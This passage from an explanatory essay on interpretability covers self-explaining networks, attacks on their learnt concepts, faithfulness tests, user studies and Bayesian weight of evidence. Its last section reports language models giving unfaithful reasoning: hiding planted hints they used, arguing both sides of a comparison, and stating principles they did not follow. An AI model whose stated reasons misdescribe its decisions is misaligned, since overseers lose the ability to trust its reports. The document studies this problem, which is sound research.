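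The self-explaining networks were also consistently and much more stable than the post-hoc explainers, as measured by the local Lipschitz estimate. They did better even though their test was stricter, since the search for the worst nearby input could use their gradients, which makes it more effective. A stronger gradient penalty increased stability but reduced accuracy somewhat, although a mild one often improved both. In one COMPAS example, two defendants differed only in whether their records listed them as African American. The network trained with the penalty gave more consistent explanations for them than the one trained without it.

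Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola presented these results as progress towards showing that the conflict between interpretability and performance is "a false dichotomy". The benchmarks are too small to give that claim much support. MNIST is so easy that nearly any reasonable network does well. The COMPAS comparison is with logistic regression, which people can already read, so it shows a benefit from added complexity but not that a black box would do no better. On CIFAR10, the best networks of the time exceeded 95% accuracy. The results do show that the penalty reduces a small network's accuracy only slightly. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, later described the original version as lacking accuracy and hard to apply to datasets more complex than MNIST.

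### An attack on the concepts

The most damaging criticism concerns stability, which the design was meant to guarantee. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) noted that the third condition limits how fast the relevances change, but not how fast the concepts change. They used the original code to train a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST, then searched for small changes to an image that would alter its concepts but not the predicted digit.

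In their main example, they altered an image of a 9 so that its concept values came close to those of a 2. The network still classified it as a 9, and it still looked like a 9 to a person. Across the test set, an altered image's concept values were typically closer to those of an image of a different digit than the values of two ordinary images of the same digit are to each other.

The stability measure misses this because, for learnt concepts, it divides the change in the relevances by the change in the concepts. In the earlier example, the concept values were 0.9 and 0.2, and the relevances were 2.0 and −1.5. If a tiny change to the image moves the concept values to 1.5 and 1.0 but leaves the relevances the same, the output is still 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5. The explanation is quite different, because the second concept has gone from nearly absent to strongly present. But the ratio is zero, the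 best possible score, because the relevances haven't changed. If they had changed a little, a larger change in the concepts would have improved the score by increasing the denominator.

Zheng and colleagues confirmed the problem in PrototypeDL, a network that Rudin had helped design. It classifies an image by measuring its distances to learnt prototypes and combining them with fixed weights. Because these weights are the same for every input, its stability score is always zero. The researchers still produced an image of a 2 that the network classified correctly even though the nearest prototype was a 0.

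The attack doesn't undermine the COMPAS result, because that network used the raw features as its concepts, so the measure divided by the change in the input. For learnt concepts, Zheng and colleagues suggested training the encoder on attacked images, or limiting how fast the concepts can change with the input. The second remedy fits the original definition. If the concepts change by at most *M* times the change in the input, and the relevances by at most *L* times the change in the concepts, then the relevances change by at most *L* × *M* times the change in the input, and both halves of the explanation are stable. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) still uses the older measure, which defines stability relative to the change in the concepts.

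Zheng and colleagues had expected the relevances to change as though the image really were a 2, and could not explain why they hardly moved. One likely reason is that the relevance network receives the image itself, not the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had deliberately given this network most of the model's capacity, so it may have recognised the 9 largely from the image. If so, the concepts contributed less to the prediction than the explanation implied.

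Madsen and colleagues make a broader version of this complaint. Many models described as interpretable have one readable step, such as a weighted sum, whose inputs come from ordinary, unreadable neural networks. They also criticize post-hoc methods, whose history they describe as a cycle of new explainers and later refutations. One solution they propose is to keep an unrestricted model and an external explainer, but train the model so that the explainer describes it accurately.

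Alvarez-Melis had already worked on a similar method. In *Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (2019), Lee, Jin, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a neural network alongside simple models they called witnesses. For each training example, the method fits a witness, such as a small decision tree, to the network's outputs on a group of similar examples. It then penalises the network wherever it disagrees with its witness. A tree with *k* levels of questions has up to 2ᵏ endpoints and can match that many examples exactly, so the group needs at least 2ᵏ + 1 examples to guarantee that the penalty constrains the network.

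They tested the method on a dataset of 7,831 molecules with 12 kinds of toxicity, and scored models by how often they ranked a toxic molecule above a harmless one. The network trained with witnesses scored 0.826, compared with 0.815 for the same network without them and 0.617 for an ordinary decision tree. A similar score for agreement between the network and its witnesses rose from 0.922 to 0.967 over the test set. Within groups of similar molecules, where a local explanation has to hold, it rose only from 0.735 to 0.759, so even the network trained with witnesses often departed from its explanation. Encouraging simple local behaviour did not reduce the network's prediction score, but requiring it to stay within a fixed distance of every witness lowered that score to 0.744.

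### Larger self-explaining models

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn made self-explaining networks work on large image datasets by fixing each feature's relevance to a class instead of letting it vary with the image. In their network, Q-SENN, each learnt feature counts for a class, against it or not at all, and each class uses about five features from a shared pool of 50. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Q-SENN reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary version.

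The restriction helped on a test with misleading backgrounds. In that dataset, each bird species appears against a typical background during training but not during testing. Q-SENN classified 67.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary network.

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) report in *CHiQPM* that a successor keeps 99% of a black box's accuracy and more than halves the accuracy gap on ImageNet. Their network can also give a less specific answer when the evidence is insufficient. It tells two species of cowbird apart by a red eye, and when the eye in a photograph was too pale to detect, it returned a set of similar black birds that included the right one. Norrenbrock and colleagues say that Q-SENN's constant assignments exceed the stability that the 2018 definition required. But PrototypeDL also had constant weights, and constant weights don't show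 whether a small change to the image could switch the features themselves.

The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Julius Adebayo, who co-authored the sanity checks for saliency maps, is also an author of this paper. Just before the model chooses a word, a concept module splits the model's internal state into three parts. The first is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 named concepts, the second is a similar sum for concepts the model found without labels, and the third is the remainder. Each word's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

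Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the loss didn't grow with scale. These results are much better evidence on the supposed dichotomy between interpretability and performance than the 2018 benchmarks were. They suggest that designers can build in some interpretability with a modest loss of performance, at least up to this size, which is small for a language model in 2026.

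The parts would add up exactly even if the named concepts were meaningless, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts don't cover. The share of each prediction that passes through the named concepts therefore matters more than the exact sum. The developers randomly dropped the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it. They say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

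A concept can also encode more than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but the name "sports" would explain only part of that effect. To discourage leakage, they often replaced the model's own concept values with the correct labels during training, especially at the start.

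They also tested whether the names made sense to people. Nine annotators read lists of words associated with 100 of the concepts, and in 55% of their responses they said the words formed a recognisable concept. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators. The words came from the training data, so the results support the names as descriptions of the text. The study doesn't test whether the vector the model uses for "sports" represents only sports.

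## Faithful to the model and useful to people

An annotator can find a concept's name sensible without knowing how the model uses the concept. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. For example, a second network trained on explanations written by people could produce similar ones for a model's decisions. These would probably read well, but nothing would ensure that they reflected how the model made those decisions.

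They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge's decision has legal consequences.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't discuss plausibility in their 2018 papers. An explanation can meet their criterion of explicitness without convincing anyone, like the one in which the blue background counted against "deer".

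Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers can't check faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. A person who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation, so people can only judge plausibility. They hold self-explaining models to the same standard as post-hoc explainers. Some researchers had treated attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each word of a text, as a built-in explanation until studies cast doubt on this.

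### Testing faithfulness by removing features

Nobody has a list of what a model relied on, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested faithfulness indirectly. They removed one feature at a time, measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated these drops with the explanation's scores for those features. They applied the test to LIME, SHAP and self-explaining networks.

Suppose an explanation gives a headache, sneezing and a cough scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing each one lowers the model's predicted probability of flu by 40, 25 and 5 points, respectively. The correlation between the scores and the drops is close to 1. If the drops were 5, 25 and 40 points instead, the correlation would be close to −1, because the explanation would have ranked the symptoms in the reverse order of their effect on the prediction.

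Most models can't accept an input with a feature missing. To remove a patch from a photograph, a researcher has to paint it black or fill it with an average colour, and the result may look unlike anything in the training data. The model's predicted probability may then fall because the photograph is strange, regardless of what the patch contributed. In a self-explaining network, the researcher can instead set a concept's coefficient to zero. In the earlier example, the contributions of 1.8 and −0.3 added up to 1.5. Setting the first coefficient to zero leaves the other contribution unchanged, so the output becomes −0.3.

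This test is cleaner, but a good result follows partly from the model's design. The model adds up the concepts' contributions, so removing a concept changes the sum by exactly that concept's contribution. The test also misses some of a feature's influence. The network computes every coefficient from the whole input, so a headache may help determine the coefficient for sneezing, and setting the headache's own coefficient to zero doesn't remove that influence.

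Any removal test can miss a feature that has a substitute. If a model predicts flu whenever a patient has a fever or chills, removing just one of these symptoms won't change the prediction for a patient who has both. The test would score both symptoms as irrelevant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves called removal a "proxy notion of importance".

Jacovi and Goldberg note that removal tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. They also class the 2018 stability measure as a test of faithfulness, one that assumes a model reasons similarly when it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. A model whose gradient changes sharply while its output barely moves can break that assumption. Like Rudin, they expect any explanation simpler than the model to be wrong somewhere. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explainer is for a particular task or group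 of inputs, and a correlation at least measures faithfulness by degree.

### How data scientists use explanations

An explanation has to be usable as well as faithful. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with census data and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and which people can read directly. The other five used SHAP on a black-box model.

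The researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole dataset, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about this. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the jump at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

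That participant was using the additive model, so the chart was faithful in showing that the model favoured people aged 38. Rudin's remedy, a readable model, makes a fault like this visible, but a reader can still explain it away.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half of them saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and were about as willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness. Kaur and co-authors (2024) later reported that several studies had found both ordinary users and practitioners misusing and over-trusting such tools.

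### Five principles from human explanation

Three of the people behind the 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, also worked on the 2021 paper with Alvarez-Melis. The 2021 paper argues that interpretability is "fundamentally a human-centered concept". Alvarez-Melis and colleagues complain that researchers usually start from a mathematical idea of importance and only later, if at all, ask whether people can use the resulting explanations. They cite both 2018 papers by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, along with work by Jacovi and Goldberg, as examples of research that relies entirely on mathematical tests.

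In the abstract of *Ideal made real* (2021), a talk for the University of California, Irvine, Alvarez-Melis described the new framework as inspired by research on human explanation in the social sciences. The paper proposes five principles:

- An explanation should be contrastive, answering why the model predicted one outcome instead of another.
- It should be exhaustive, with a reason against every alternative. A cough alone doesn't explain a diagnosis of pneumonia, because other diseases also cause coughs.
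- It should be modular, breaking a prediction into simple parts.
- It should use quantities that people easily understand.
- It should be parsimonious, including only the most relevant facts.

The idea that people explain by contrast comes from the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who criticised post-hoc explanation). The principle of modularity draws on another philosopher, Carl Hempel. As normally used, LIME and SHAP score all features at once and explain only the predicted outcome, so they do poorly on the first three principles.

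The 2019 version of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' framework required explanations to separate base rates, meaning how common each outcome is to begin with, from the evidence about the particular case. The later paper replaced this principle with the one about understandable quantities, but the weight of evidence still keeps base rates separate.

### The weight of evidence

The weight of evidence follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *h*, such as flu, after someone has seen evidence *e*, such as a fever:

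$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

The same rule holds for a rival hypothesis *h′*. Dividing the first equation by the second removes *P*(*e*):

$$\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(h'\mid e)}=\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}\times\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid h')}$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(h'\mid e)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}+\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid h')}$$

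The last term, the weight of evidence, is positive if the evidence favours *h* and negative if it favours *h′*. The term before it, the prior log odds, depends only on how common the two outcomes are.

Suppose one patient in ten has the flu, so the prior odds are 1:9, and a fever is twice as likely with flu as without it. A fever then raises the odds to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. The fever's weight of evidence is the natural log of 2, about 0.69. In an epidemic with prior odds of 1:1, the same fever would raise the odds to 2:1, or about 67%, but its weight would still be 0.69. People often neglect the prior odds, so they might conclude in both cases that the patient probably has the flu. LIME and SHAP divide up the final probability, which combines the prior odds with the evidence.

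Weights can also be added together. If a cough is three times as likely with flu, and the two symptoms are independent both among patients with flu and among those without it, the original odds of 1:9 become 6:9, or 40%. When symptoms are related, each weight must account for the symptoms already counted, so the weights can depend on the order. SHAP averages over all orders, while this method uses one. For inputs with many features, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues group related features, such as all the respiratory symptoms, and give each group one weight.

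### Ruling out alternatives in steps

A doctor choosing between a thousand diseases would learn little from one comparison of flu with everything else. The 2021 method therefore rules out some alternatives at each step. It might first explain why the evidence favours viral over bacterial diseases, and then why the evidence favours flu over other viral diseases. If the classes have no natural grouping, an algorithm looks for a split that the evidence strongly supports, with a penalty for very uneven groups. Each step roughly halves the number of remaining classes, so a thousand classes take about ten steps.

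Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tried the method on a random forest that sorted news articles into six sections of a website. The forest gave one article a 75% probability of belonging to the business section. The explanation took three steps:

| Section or sections favoured | Ruled out | Prior log odds | Weight of evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, social media, world | Entertainment, lifestyle, technology | 0.03 | 1.96 | 88% |
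| Business, social media | World | 0.02 | 3.74 | 98% |
| Business | Social media | 1.00 | 0.92 | 87% |

Each probability follows from the sum of the two numbers before it, and multiplying the three probabilities gives the forest's 75%. In the last step, the prior contributed slightly more than the evidence because the data contained nearly three times as many business articles as social media ones. A single list of feature scores would not have shown the prior's contribution.

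### The study with ten practitioners

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested the tool on ten machine-learning practitioners, chosen at random from 41 survey respondents. Each took a tutorial of about 40 minutes, then used the tool to answer questions about the forest while thinking aloud.

Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities. They spent about a third of the tutorial on the subject, and most participants ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They could still answer questions in which the priors mattered, perhaps because the tool displayed the class probabilities. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value.

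The stepwise explanations worked better. Seven of the ten participants used them to accurately answer questions about why the model had rejected particular sections, and one called them a "story of how the prediction was made". Participants who spent longer on the tutorial also tended to answer more accurately. Some experienced participants wouldn't have added the tool to their own work but thought it could help explain predictions to customers.

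This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers acknowledge that ten people are too few for statistical analysis, and that working on someone else's data may not resemble a normal day's work. No participant used LIME or SHAP for the same tasks, because the paper compares the three methods only on stability. The study can't show that people do better with the weight of evidence than with an ordinary attribution, or with no explanation.

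### Useful explanations that are wrong

An explanation can also be useful but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. People would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on. A real system would have a similar effect if its explanations tended to look better when the model was right.

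The 2021 study has a related problem. To compute a feature's weight, the tool needs the probability of the feature's value within each class, which a random forest doesn't calculate. The tool estimated it with a simpler model, Gaussian naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class. But the news data included overlapping features, such as the share of unique words in an article and the same share without very common words. Naive Bayes treats these as separate evidence, so it can count the same information twice. The totals in the table agree with the forest, but naive Bayes determines how each total is divided among features, and that division may not match how the forest used them.

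Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested how accurately they could estimate weights, but the model they were explaining was a naive Bayes classifier, so the assumption was true. They caution that they did not measure the error when the assumption is false. The likelihoods are even harder to estimate for images. In the 2019 paper, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimated them for handwritten digits with a separate neural network, so the explanation of one black box depended on another.

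The researchers graded answers against a key they had written in advance, giving credit for picking out features with large weights. This checks whether people can read the tool's output. One question could also have tested faithfulness, because it asked how to change an article to make the forest more confident. The researchers could have run the forest on the changed articles to see whether the explanations led people to correct predictions about the model.

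### Language models' stated reasons

Researchers now run tests like this on language models, which can explain their answers in ordinary prose. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. These texts usually sound plausible, so the main doubt is whether they are faithful.

For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic inserted hints about the answers into the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

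Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode. A low rate doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful, because a better model may contradict itself less often.

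Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured whether stated reasons help to predict what a model will do next. A model first decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient who differs in at most two features. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

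$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the accuracy of the predictions. If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, the score is 7/25, or 28%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the stated reasons contained real information.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations also led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

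Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better for prediction, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, on scores of 30% to 36%. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from models with no access to the original model's reasoning still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. An explanation that helps people predict a model is valuable, but that help is only partial evidence that the explanation describes how the model works.

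*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, because the same model can give different answers and different reasons when someone repeats a question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness for Qwen3-32B. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while the explanations scored 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the explanations' shortfall from a perfect score.

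*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which the chain of thought fails as an explanation because it leaves out important parts of the decision. Nothing in it is false, but a reader couldn't predict from it what the model would do. In the paper's tests on a small reasoning model, interpretability tools gave no improvement.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) shows that explanations can become more plausible while becoming less faithful. The researchers asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often. Guiding the models with rationales produced smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people would have chosen, but those edits changed the models' decisions less often.
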